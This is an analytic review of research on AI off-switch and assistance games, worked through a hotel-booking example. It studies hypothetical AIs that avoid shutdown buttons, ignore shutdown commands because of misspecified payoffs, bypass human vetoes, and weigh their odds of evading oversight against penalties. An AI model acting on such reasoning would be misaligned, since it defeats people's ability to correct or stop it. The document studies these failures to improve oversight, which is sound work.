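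Dessein's principal knows less than the agent, whereas Harriet in the basic off-switch game knows exactly what each hotel is worth to her. Her veto brings in information that Robbie lacks, so Dessein's result is not an argument against her off switch. Now suppose that only Robbie knows what a hotel is worth to Harriet, that the value lies between −60 and +40, and that Robbie recommends every hotel worth more than −b to her. Up to b = 40, the recommended hotels are good for her on average, so she accepts them all and her veto makes no difference. At b = 50, letting Robbie decide alone would leave her with −4.5 on average, while the veto guarantees her 0 (own calculation).

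People usually want off switches because they fear an AI with an extreme bias, and in that case Dessein's result also favours keeping the veto. They also can't be sure how large an AI's bias is, while the calculations above assume that Harriet knows it exactly. For routine decisions with a known, small bias, the economics favours setting a fixed limit on what the AI may do and leaving it free to act within that limit.

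The case for delegation weakens if the AI chooses what to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert whose ideal action only partly agrees with the decision-maker's, and who decides how much to learn about each. An expert with the final say learns what it needs for its own ideal action. If it can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on that kind of information, so the expert has a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both. In the cases they characterize, the decision-maker does better taking advice than delegating. An AI agent that plans its own research is in much the same position, because Harriet's power to ignore Robbie's advice affects which hotels Robbie looks into.

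### When the human sends the message

In the off-switch game, information about preferences flows the other way, from the human to the AI. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the AI a set of choices she has made, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The AI uses these to estimate her payoff function and how uncertain that estimate is. It then decides whether to try a new recipe at once, keep the best one she knows, or propose the new one and let her decide.

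Despite its name, Benavoli and colleagues' model keeps the common payoff, so the robot gets whatever payoff the human gets from the chosen recipe. They add an account of how the robot forms its beliefs, which they think earlier versions lacked. They also object that the irrational human in Wängberg and colleagues' model, who minimizes her own payoff, is artificial. In their own model, the human chooses with random noise or can't tell close options apart.

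The main results agree with those of the original game, including that a robot defers to a human who makes noisy choices only if it is uncertain what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her payoff, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes deferred. The simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because the robot knew the distribution from which the human's tastes were drawn, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

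They also prove that the human's best message is honest. This result depends on the common payoff, because a robot that wants what she wants will use the truth as she would. They mention one exception, in which noise is about to make her choose wrongly and a misleading message might happen to correct the error. They expect honesty to be best over repeated interactions but leave the proof to future work.

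Without the common payoff, Harriet also has a reason to lie. Suppose Robbie has a bias of 10 and asks her to put a number on the hotel, which she values at −5. If she answers truthfully, Robbie will book it, because −5 + 10 is positive. She does better to say −20, so that Robbie won't book it. Robbie can foresee this, so it treats any negative number as a plain "no", meaning only that her value lies between −40 and 0. On average, hotels in that range are worth −20 to her and −10 to Robbie, so it accepts her answer (own calculation). Robbie can no longer infer her exact value from a negative number, but her "no" still works until the bias exceeds 20, the same limit as for her veto.

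## What if the AI has learned the wrong version of the human's payoff?

In the last two sections, Robbie often wanted something Harriet didn't, such as a commission. An AI with the wrong model of her payoff can also work against her, even while trying to maximize that payoff. Its designers intended a common payoff, but the AI acts as if it had a different one. Such an error is a misspecification if the AI can't correct it by learning.

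Suppose hotels are worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet, as before, and she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Robbie knows her error rate but wrongly believes that every hotel is worth between 10 and 60 to her. It calculates that booking at once is worth 35 and deferring is worth 0.95 × 35 = 33.25, so booking at once seems better by 1.75 points. If Robbie asked anyway and she said no, it would treat her answer as a mistake, because it believes she should accept every hotel. In fact, she would get 16.7 on average if Robbie deferred and 10 if it booked at once (own calculation).

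The veto condition fails here, as it does for an AI with a large commission, because Robbie expects the hotels Harriet vetoes to be worth +35 on average.

More evidence can make Robbie's error worse. Harriet vetoes 41% of all hotels, 38% because they are bad and 3% by mistake. If Robbie can revise its estimate of her error rate but not its belief about the hotels, it will count every veto as a mistake and conclude that she gets 41% of her answers wrong. Bypassing her will then look better by about 14 points instead of 1.75 (own calculation).

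Even a little doubt about its model could lead Robbie to defer. Suppose it gives the true range a probability of 1%. Two vetoes in a row, on different hotels, would raise that to about 40%, and Robbie defers once the probability reaches 21%. But at 1% it still prefers to bypass her, so its developers would have to make it ask the first few times. If Robbie gives the true range a probability of 0, no number of vetoes can raise it (own calculation).

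### Learning from a misread human

To infer what people want from what they do, an AI needs a model of how people act on their wishes, and nobody has a fully accurate one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases in behavior can be constructed that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred payoff. It also identifies assumptions, which it considers reasonable, under which the error in the payoff grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. If those assumptions hold, more accurate models of human behavior will reliably produce better inferences. If they don't, an AI could predict people's behavior almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what they want.

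Misunderstanding a person's mistakes can do more damage than the mistakes themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a person is irrational with robots that always assume the noisily rational human described earlier. The wrong assumption did far more harm than any difference between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because the top one is too far away to see. A robot that assumes the person can see both will conclude that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more.

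An AI can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose Harriet books an expensive room because the website showed her no other, but Robbie assumes she also saw a cheaper one. Robbie may conclude that she likes paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a worst case in which a person's choice is, by her real payoff, the worst of the options the robot thinks she had. The robot then learns something close to the opposite of what she wants. Some errors about the available options do much less harm than others, so designers may be able to err in a safer direction.

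### When the model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues examine how a wrong model of the human's payoff affects a robot's obedience. Their case for disobeying an imperfect human rests on what they call the autonomy advantage, which is how much better the robot's own choice does, on average, than the human's order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of 0, so a robot must sometimes disobey to do better than the human's orders.

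The argument assumes that the robot knows which features of an action matter to the human, such as a hotel's comfort and location, and has to learn only how much each one matters. If the robot's model lacks a feature that matters, the advantage can become negative, and Milli and colleagues warn of "rebellion regret". In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked features obeyed less often than it should have, and the human could have been better off with a robot that followed orders.

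One of their proofs shows how this can happen with the first order. Suppose three hotels score −1, 0 and +1 on comfort, and the same on location. Whatever weights Harriet gives these two features, the middle hotel can't be the single best choice, because one of the others always scores at least as well. If she orders the middle hotel because it is quiet, a robot with no feature for noise will overrule her, since it can't find any preferences that would make her order right.

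Extra features, by contrast, make a robot obey more often than it would with exactly the right ones. A robot that also considers the color of the curtains, which Harriet doesn't care about, eventually learns to ignore the curtains and gains the full autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

Some errors are harmless if the designers choose the right learning method. If the human is noisily rational, a robot that acts on whichever preferences best explain her orders will choose the same action even if its value for her unreliability, β, is wrong. Doubling β doubles all its estimates of her payoffs but doesn't change which option ranks highest. A robot that averages over all the preferences she might have may choose differently if β is wrong.

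Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. A robot with the right features would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot finds that it would often have refused, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, robots that took the test did better than robots that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing.

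The test can fail if the error also affects what the AI observes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes an AI whose model treats two different actions, one better and one worse, as the same action. The human always picks the better one. The AI's predictions always match what it observes, so it passes the test with a perfect score, but when it acts for itself it always performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the AI will always ignore shutdown commands.

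### Four ways to get around a shutdown command

Carey wrote "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", which first appeared in 2017, in reply to the off-switch paper. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) He adapts the model of Milli and colleagues, in which the AI decides at each step whether to follow the human's recommendation. He adds the possibility that the AI has the wrong formula for the human's payoff, as well as "button states", in which the human can recommend shutdown.

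In all his examples, the AI can take a safe option worth 1 to the human or begin a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. The AI has the correct formula with probability 90%. Otherwise, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, and the AI believes the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Its uncertainty about θ then no longer makes it cautious, because both values are greater than 1, and it begins the plan whatever the human recommends.

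With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, the AI has the wrong formula and the plan is worth −50, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. Even if she makes no mistakes, the best she can expect without an off switch is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05. An AI that always had the correct formula would give her 1.5 (own calculation).

Soares and colleagues set four conditions for a corrigible AI. It should want to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, have no incentive to stop people from pressing it, have no incentive to press it itself, and create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Carey gives four scenarios that together violate all these conditions.

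| Scenario | What the AI does | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| The human can recommend shutdown during the plan, and the AI decides whether to comply | With the wrong formula, it continues | Shut down when someone presses the button |
| Fixed code makes the AI comply, but it can avoid the button state | With the wrong formula, it avoids the button state | Don't prevent the press; create only agents that obey |
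| The AI can avoid the button state, but gets 100 points for shutting down | With either formula, it shuts itself down | Don't press the button yourself |
| The AI gets as much for shutting down as it expected from continuing, plus 0.01 points if it avoids the button state | With the wrong formula, it avoids the button state | Don't prevent the press; create only agents that obey |

The first scenario fails because the AI gets 0 for shutting down and believes that continuing is worth at least 2. The human's best expected payoff is still −1.05, so adding the switch doesn't raise it.

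Fixed code would solve this problem if the AI had no way around it. The human could recommend the safe option and then order a shutdown if the AI began the plan anyway. This strategy would give her 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. She could raise that average to 1.45 by letting the plan run when she knows it is worth 2, which is nearly what she would get from an AI that never had the wrong formula (own calculation).

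In the second scenario, the AI can reach the same plan by a route that avoids the button state. It assumes that the human follows her interests except for random slips less than 1% of the time. Because it is convinced that the plan is good for her, it thinks she would order a shutdown only by accident. It therefore expects to gain less than 0.07 points by avoiding the button state (own calculation). That is enough for it to take this route, so she has no chance to prevent a loss of 50.

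A reward of 100 for shutting down removes that motive, because no other outcome is worth as much to the AI under either formula. But an AI with the correct formula shuts itself down too, so the human always gets 0.

The last scenario uses utility indifference, in which the AI gets exactly as much from shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. The AI enters the button state, where the human can stop it, if avoiding that state would lose it 0.01 points. But if it would gain 0.01 points by avoiding the button state, perhaps because it can use the switch's hardware for something else, it stays away and she can't stop it. The same game could describe an AI deciding whether to remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, so Carey thinks it also bears on whether an AI would create obedient agents.

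Carey chose the 10% chance of a programming error and the loss of 50 for his examples, so the examples show that the guarantee can fail but not how often it would. He argues that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause failures similar to those from the sign error. The earlier theorems don't rule out these failures, because they assume that the AI draws correct conclusions about the human's payoff from her actions.

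### Fully updated deference

Once an AI has learned everything it can about the human's payoff, it gains no information from her answer and loses its reason to defer. Critics at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded.) The AI doesn't know the color. If it let people switch it off, they would probably use a lot of that color in whatever they chose to make. But the AI would achieve more of its goal by staying on, finding out the color and then making the paperclips. It has no doubt that it should make paperclips, so learning about people's preferences doesn't correct that mistake.

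The same thing can happen with a much smaller error. Suppose street noise makes every hotel worth 10 points less to Harriet than Robbie's model implies, and the model has no way to represent noise. Robbie can predict which hotels she will veto, but it treats the vetoes it can't explain as mistakes. It values booking at once at 20 and deferring at 24, as it would with a bias of 10. If it can first learn what each hotel is worth according to its model and then decide alone, it expects 24.5, because it can also book the hotels worth between −10 and 0 to her. Her payoff falls from 18 when Robbie defers to 17.5 when it decides alone (own calculation).

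An AI that expects to learn more later can therefore have a reason to avoid being shut down now. If its model were correct, avoiding shutdown would not harm Harriet, as in the earlier travel diary example.

If Robbie overestimates Harriet's payoff from every hotel by b points and then decides alone, she loses b²/200 points on average, for b up to 40. She loses half a point when b is 10, 2 points when b is 20 and 8 points when b is 40, where Robbie books every hotel (own calculation).

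In one of his replies, which Astral Codex Ten published with responses from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Russell argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible payoff only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero. Even then, he says, an AI whose payoff was 0.1% off would give people at least 99.9% of what a perfect one would, which is probably far more than they could achieve by themselves. However, Russell measures the error by its effect on people, and a small mistake in a formula can have a very large effect, as Carey's minus sign shows.

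Yudkowsky answers that an AI will stop asking once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule anyone can currently state would leave the AI's average estimate far from what people value, and that maximizing this average would be disastrous.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much is gained by having an AI learn people's values instead of writing them down. Russell compares this approach to writing a program that finds square roots, which is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that it is progress toward an AI that nobody would need to switch off. But he says that if the rule for learning values is wrong, the AI will pursue whatever it has learned and resist attempts to correct the rule.

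Astral Codex Ten takes no side but suggests that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's answer requires designers to give the truth some probability from the start. That is easy for a few hotels, but Carey points out that reasoning about every possible world and every possible payoff is intractable. Developers would have to use approximations that let the AI keep learning whatever turned out to matter.

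### Resting safety on one small part

Defenders of assistance games can fairly reply that any method may fail if someone implements it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who invented the off-switch game, left the effects of misspecification to future work and warned that an AI too confident in its judgments would be difficult to correct. Carey accepts that their theorems apply if the AI's prior and its payoff formula contain no errors.

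If an AI's willingness to defer depends on the same model that guides the rest of its behavior, a single error can both make it dangerous and stop it from deferring. If safe behavior requires 20 parts to work, and each has a 1% chance of a critical error, at least one will fail about 18% of the time. If deference depends on the same 20 parts, the AI may also fail to defer in exactly those cases. A separate shutdown mechanism with its own 1% chance of failure would reduce the probability that both safe behavior and shutdown fail to about 0.18%, assuming the errors are independent (own calculation).

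Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one module small and simple enough for developers to verify its code rigorously. The module must be able to override the AI's actions, and the AI must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it and should have some small incentive to keep it. These requirements must hold even if the developers have made large errors in the AI's payoff formula, its prior or its list of available actions. When MIRI announced the paper, it similarly argued that an AI that learns its payoff still needs additional lines of defense.

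Carey thinks that researchers could describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but he doesn't present one. Fixed code overrides the AI in his examples, but preventing the AI from going around the module is harder. If designers could keep the AI exactly indifferent to shutdown, its behavior would often be undefined, because it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. They could tell it to let the human break such ties, but it would be indifferent wherever shutdown was possible and would leave every decision there to her, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. A very weak incentive to keep the module might be enough, since a loss of 0.01 points kept the AI from avoiding the button in Carey's example. However, the incentive would have to work despite errors in the rest of the system.

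## How much of the guarantee survives when payoffs are only partly shared?

Carey wants part of the AI to ensure shutdown whatever the AI's payoff. Other researchers leave the decision to the AI and work out how far its payoff can differ from the human's before that decision harms her. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove several guarantees of this kind. The strongest holds for some games in the class called potential games, where the players need not have a common payoff.

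### Play or ask, trust or oversee

Overman and Bayati start with a trained AI whose behavior is fixed. At each step, it proposes an action. A separate control layer then chooses between "play", which carries the action out, and "ask", which offers it for review. At the same moment, the human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". If the control layer asks and the human oversees, she either replaces the action or shuts the system down. In the other three cases, the action goes ahead.

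Playing and asking are what earlier sections called bypassing and deferring. The human can't stop an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati designed the model this way to find out when an AI would defer voluntarily. They are thinking more of people who trust an AI too much or can't keep up with its decisions than of an AI trying to escape control.

The off-switch game is a special case of this model, with one decision and a human who always oversees. Here the AI asks when its reward makes asking worthwhile, whereas in the off-switch game it defers because it is uncertain what the human wants. Both players see the same situation. Each player's value is the sum of its expected rewards over all steps, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

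### What a potential game allows

In a potential game, each player's value is the shared function, Φ, plus a private term that its own plan can't affect:

V_A = Φ + D_A and V_H = Φ + D_H.

D_A depends only on the human's plan, and D_H depends only on the AI's. In an earlier example, Harriet got 5 extra points for being asked, and those points belong in D_H.

A commission doesn't fit this pattern. If the players in a potential game change their plans one at a time and end up where they began, their gains must add up to 0, because each gain is a change in Φ. Suppose Robbie earns a commission of b and books without asking, and Harriet would approve everything. If Robbie starts asking, its payoff stays the same. If Harriet then switches to vetoing everything, she loses 10 on average. Robbie gains 10 + b by going back to booking without asking, and Harriet's payoff stays the same when she goes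 back to approving everything. The gains add up to b, so this is a potential game only if the commission is 0 (own calculation).

### The local alignment theorem

Overman and Bayati add a condition they call the ask-burden assumption, which requires that D_H not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in any one situation. The Harriet who enjoys being asked violates it, because she loses her 5 points when Robbie stops asking.

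Their Theorem 1 covers potential games that meet this condition. If the AI switches from asking to playing in one situation and its own value doesn't fall, the human's value doesn't fall either. The proof has four steps, where Δ is the change the switch causes.

1. The human's plan stays the same, so D_A does too, and ΔV_A = ΔΦ.
2. The AI doesn't lose by switching, so ΔΦ is at least 0.
3. The human's value changes by ΔV_H = ΔΦ + ΔD_H.
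4. The ask-burden assumption makes ΔD_H at least 0, so ΔV_H is at least 0 as well.

So if bypassing the human would leave her worse off, the AI would also be worse off and would rather ask. Overman and Bayati extend the result to an AI that stops asking in one situation after another, as long as each switch benefits the AI and the human's plan doesn't change.

The theorem depends mainly on the ask-burden assumption. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives ΔD_H = ΔV_H − ΔV_A, so the assumption means that whenever the AI stops asking, the human gains at least as much as the AI does. The theorem follows from this in one short step. Because the game is a potential game, D_H doesn't depend on the human's plan, so designers can check the assumption for whichever plan is easiest. If the human always trusts the AI, the only effect of asking is the burden it causes, so the assumption requires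 only that this burden be at least as great for the human as for the AI (own calculation).

When the assumption fails, the conclusion can fail too. Suppose the Harriet who enjoys being asked also gives the wrong answer 35% of the time. Robbie then gets 8.9 from the booking if it defers to her and 10 if it bypasses her, so it gains 1.1 by not asking. Harriet's payoff falls from 13.9 to 10 when Robbie bypasses her (own calculation).

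### Strict shutdown with unequal rewards

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati also describe a "strict shutdown" arrangement in which the rewards differ. Overseeing always shuts the AI down, which is worth 0 to both players. When the AI asks, only the human loses reward, by an amount c. The proposed action must be worth at least as much to the human as to the AI.

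Here v_H and v_A are those two values, and q is the probability that the human oversees. By playing instead of asking, the AI gains q · v_A and the human gains q · v_H + c. If the AI gains, v_A is positive, so v_H is positive too and the human gains at least as much.

Overman and Bayati say that strict shutdown produces a potential game, but their proof of the ask-burden condition assumes this without showing it. With a single decision, the round trip used above for the commission gives a total of v_A − v_H, so the game has a potential only if the two values are equal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover unequal values here, although the direct argument in the previous paragraph does (own calculation).

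That argument applies only to a Robbie that is less keen on a hotel than Harriet is, which excludes one that earns a commission. If a hotel is worth −5 to Harriet and +5 to Robbie, Robbie gains by bypassing her exactly when she would have shut it down, and she loses 5 points minus whatever she would have lost by being asked. Any AI that is more eager to act than the human fails the last condition of strict shutdown in the same way.

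### When the two values are merely close

Overman and Bayati also prove two weaker results for players whose payoffs don't fit the theorem.

Suppose the human's value and the AI's never differ by more than δ, whatever plans they follow. When the AI stops asking, the difference between the two values can change by at most 2δ, from δ in one player's favor to δ in the other's. So if the AI gains more than 2δ by doing so, the human must gain too.

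This result is little help with a biased AI. Robbie's commission makes the two values differ by up to b. Robbie gains 0.4b − 8 by bypassing Harriet, which is less than 2b for every positive b, so the result never applies. With a commission of 30, for example, Robbie gains 4 and Harriet loses 8 (own calculation). A large gain for the AI would be reassuring, but in the harmful cases the gain is too small for the result to apply.

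The second result splits each player's reward at every step into a shared part and a private part, which lies between −κ and +κ. Over all future steps, the private rewards add up to at most

κ + γκ + γ²κ + … = κ/(1 − γ).

Each player's value is therefore within κ/(1 − γ) of the value of the shared rewards alone. To get from the AI's gain to the human's, the proof uses this limit four times, once for each player before the switch and once for each player after it. If the AI doesn't lose by switching from asking to playing, the human loses at most

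4κ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 0.4/0.01 = 40. In the gridworld experiment described below, the penalty is 0.1 for asking one question and 50 for a safety violation. The bound therefore does not rule out that private rewards as small as the penalty for a question could lead to harm almost as bad as a violation. For the bound to guarantee that the human loses no more than 1 point, designers would have to keep private rewards to at most 0.0025 per step (own calculation).

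The bound is so loose because it covers the case where private rewards are as harmful as possible at every step. Even for a single decision, it greatly overstates the harm. If Robbie has a commission of 30, we can treat U_H + 15 as the shared part, which leaves each player a private part of 15. The bound on Harriet's loss is then 60, but she actually loses 8 (own calculation). The earlier condition on bias gives a much better answer for the hotel, but using it requires knowing how the AI's payoff differs from the human's, while κ requires only the size of the difference.

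### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati's main experiments use a shared reward, so they test whether two players with a common payoff can learn to coordinate, not whether deference survives a conflict. Both players lose points for every unsafe action, every question and every act of oversight. Designers don't need to know the AI's original reward, but they have to list the unsafe actions in each situation, and assistance games were meant to spare them much of that kind of work.

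In the first experiment, the researchers trained an AI to reach a goal along dirt paths in a simulated 10-by-12 grid, then put lava across the paths in three places. The AI's fixed route ran through all three. The simulated human could recognize danger but didn't know where the goal was, so when she stepped in, she picked a safe move at random. Each unsafe move lowered the shared reward by 50, and each question or act of oversight lowered it by 0.1.

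The two players learned separately, each adjusting its own choices to raise the reward. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Intervention fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%, as the players stopped checking safe squares. Random corrections were enough to get the AI past the lava and to the goal, so the human's oversight was useful even though she knew less about the task than the AI did.

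The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email, file systems and payment services. The user's instructions leave out something important, as when one user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, turned each scenario into a sequence of safe and risky steps and estimated the risks. Overman and Bayati then trained two versions of another language model, Qwen3, one to play the AI and one to play the human. They used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing, and repeated the training ten times.

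At risky steps, the trained AI asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, those figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. At the start of training, both models already checked about 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones. Their prompts told them to check if a task was ambiguous or an action could be harmful. Much of what they learned was therefore not to check safe steps. No person took part, and the models only chose between one-word answers. No tool ran, so whether a mistake happened depended on the risk estimates.

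Even with a shared reward, the players might have settled on a bad outcome. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to unlock a smart lock for everyone who was emailed a party invitation. Without a check, there is an 80% chance of a mistake with the guest list, which would deduct 40 points. Asking and overseeing each deduct 3 points. The shared payoffs for this step alone are as follows (own calculation).

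| | The human trusts | The human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The AI plays | −32 | −35 |
| The AI asks | −35 | −6 |

If the human trusts, asking only loses 3 points, and if the AI plays, overseeing only loses 3 points. "Play" and "trust" are therefore an equilibrium, although it is 26 points worse than "ask" and "oversee". Overman and Bayati prove that if the players can avoid all unsafe actions, some safe pair of plans uses the least oversight, and neither player can do better by changing only their own plan without causing a risk. They don't prove that the players will learn these plans. In this example, the AI does better by asking once it expects the human to oversee more than about 9% of the time (own calculation). The models started well above that level.

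An appendix repeats the gridworld experiment with unequal penalties. Each question carries a penalty of 0.05 for the AI alone, and each act of oversight carries a penalty of 0.5 for the human alone. The players still reached zero violations, with the AI asking at about 40% of steps and the human overseeing at about 32%. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because asking penalizes the AI but not the human. The bound with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 applies but allows a loss of 200, or four violations. Using the actual range of each player's penalties lowers that to 55, which is still more than one violation (own calculation).

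The size of the penalty explains the result better than the bound does, because both players still lose 50 from a violation. In a single step, the AI benefits from asking if doing so cuts the chance of a violation by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the human benefits from overseeing if doing so cuts it by more than 1 point (own calculation). They disagree only about who should make the effort to prevent violations. A fairer test of partly shared payoffs would reward the AI for something the human considers unsafe, for example by paying it a commission on hotels that Harriet would veto.

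### Two AIs and one human

Adding a second AI can undermine deference even when everyone has the same payoff. In the main model of Agrawal and colleagues, two AIs each choose whether to act, wait for the human's approval or switch off. Both AIs and the human receive the same payoff from any given outcome, but the AIs are unsure what that payoff is and may hold different beliefs about it.

If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse for either AI, for the same reason as in the basic off-switch game. If she does make mistakes, the result depends on how the two actions combine. Suppose one assistant is choosing a hotel for Harriet and another is choosing a flight. If the value of the two bookings together is the sum of their separate values, the flight adds the same amount whatever the hotel assistant does, so it doesn't affect whether that assistant does better by waiting. Agrawal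 and colleagues prove that in this case, two assistants that would each strictly prefer to wait if alone will both wait, and that this is the game's only equilibrium without random choices.

If the value of one booking depends on the other, each assistant has to consider how much its own booking adds to the other's. Suppose each belief follows a bell curve with Russell's average of 10 and the same spread as his range, and Harriet's unreliability, β, is 30. An assistant then asks Harriet first as long as its booking adds no more than about 13.9 points on average. A booking on its own adds 10, so an assistant acting alone asks. But if the hotel and the flight are worth 5 points more together than separately, each adds 15 once the other assistant has committed to booking. Both assistants can therefore book without asking, and neither can do better by changing only its own plan (own calculation).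 Agrawal and colleagues call the case where deference carries over "knife-edge", because even small departures from simple addition can break it.

They also give an example without a common payoff, in which two countries use AIs to respond to a threat to undersea cables. If both AIs wait for their governments, each gets 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Each AI does better by waiting unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act (own calculation). Both get more when both wait than when both act, and each would wait if the other were switched off. But an AI may act because it expects the other to, so a government could make its own AI willing to wait and still find that it acts.

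*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) examines both common and conflicting payoffs. Each of two robots can choose action α, action β or to ask a human. The human picks the best available outcome if she decides rationally and the worst otherwise. In the common-payoff case, the robots don't know which of two sets of payoffs applies.

| Robot 1 and robot 2 choose | First set | Second set |
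|---|---|---|
| α and α | 3 | 3 |
| α and β | 4 | 1 |
| β and α | 1 | 4 |
| β and β | 2 | 2 |

If the two sets are equally likely, both robots can get 3 for certain by choosing α. If both ask, they get 4 when the human is right and 1 when she is wrong, so asking is better for both if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. Greater confidence again makes the robots less willing to defer. If they are 90% sure that the first set applies, she has to be right about 95% of the time before both will ask (own calculation).

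Dable-Heath and colleagues then make the robots unsure whether they have a common payoff or are in conflict. In some cases, a robot becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational, which the researchers call counterintuitive. However, the model makes supervision look more attractive to robots in conflict than it could be. In the conflict game, the two robots' payoffs always add up to 5. Yet if both ask a rational human, the model gives each robot its best payoff of 4, a total of 8 (own calculation), which no decision by the human could produce. The researchers also study a defending AI that faces an adversary, where only the defender can ask the human.

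### When an attacker adapts

An AI can share a person's payoff exactly and still leave her worse off if someone else responds to its presence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that advises a defender who faces an attacker. The AI shares the defender's payoff, while the attacker has his own.

Part of the problem is that the AI may not know who is asking for its advice. Suppose the two players are looking for a treasure in one of two places, and they split it if both look in the right one. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her expected share rises to three-quarters, but if it tells both players, her share stays at half. In other games, the AI can help her by revealing only some facts.

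Mattsson and colleagues prove a more general limit for games of pure conflict that are too complex for the players to solve by themselves. If an AI's public advice always lets the defender find her best plan, it also always lets an equally capable attacker find his, because finding the attacker's best plan is a much easier calculation once someone knows the defender's. The proof assumes that both players receive the same advice and can understand it, so a company could avoid this limit by checking who its users are.

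Private advice can backfire too. In another example, the world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses between L and R. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | The attacker chooses L | The attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| The defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| The defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
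| The defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker's best response is R, which gives the defender 3. Now suppose the AI can see the state and tell the defender privately. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess is worth 1 more to her than declining, so the AI always tells her. The attacker expects this and switches to L. The defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2, while the attacker's stays at 1.

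The loss can be much larger when the AI's messages are public and the attacker can verify them. Suppose the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know her strength, he makes a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. An AI that shares her payoff will reveal when she is strong, because this deters him and raises her payoff to 3. But when she is weak, he infers it from the AI's silence and makes a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

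In both examples, the defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Switching it off beforehand would have the same effect, and because the AI shares her payoff, it would not object. But this works only if the attacker sees that the AI is off and believes it will stay off. In the guessing game, once he has chosen R, secretly turning the AI back on would raise the defender's payoff from 3 to 4 (own calculation). The AI and the defender would both gain by breaking the commitment, so an attacker who foresees this will choose L from the start.

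## Why might an AI with its own goals accept shutdown?

An AI that would prefer to bypass the human may still defer if the attempt could fail, if it would be penalized for trying, or if it gains more by continuing to work with her. Suppose Robbie earns a 30-point commission on each booking. Booking without asking is then worth 40 points to Robbie and asking is worth 36, so an expected penalty of more than 4 points would make it ask (own calculation).

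### Penalties and the chance of failure

Suppose now that an attempt to bypass Harriet can fail. It succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, she switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. An attempt is then worth 40s, while asking is worth 36, so Robbie does better by trying to bypass her than by asking only if s is above 90%. The threshold is this high because Harriet's vetoes take away only 4 of the 40 points. With a commission of 100, the threshold would be 71%. However large the commission, it never falls below 60%, the rate at which she says yes (own calculation).

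Harriet can deter a Robbie with better odds of success by adding a penalty for failed attempts. If the commission is 30 and s is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the penalty must exceed (40s − 36)/(1 − s) points (own calculation).

| Robbie's chance of success | Penalty for failure needed to make it ask |
|---|---|
| 90% or less | None |
| 95% | 40 |
| 99% | 360 |
| 99.9% | 3,960 |

This kind of deference weakens as the AI becomes more capable, and it disappears once the AI is sure to succeed. It also depends on the AI's estimate of its chances, which could be too high. An AI that meets the veto condition from the earlier section has neither problem, because it would defer even if nothing could stop it from acting.

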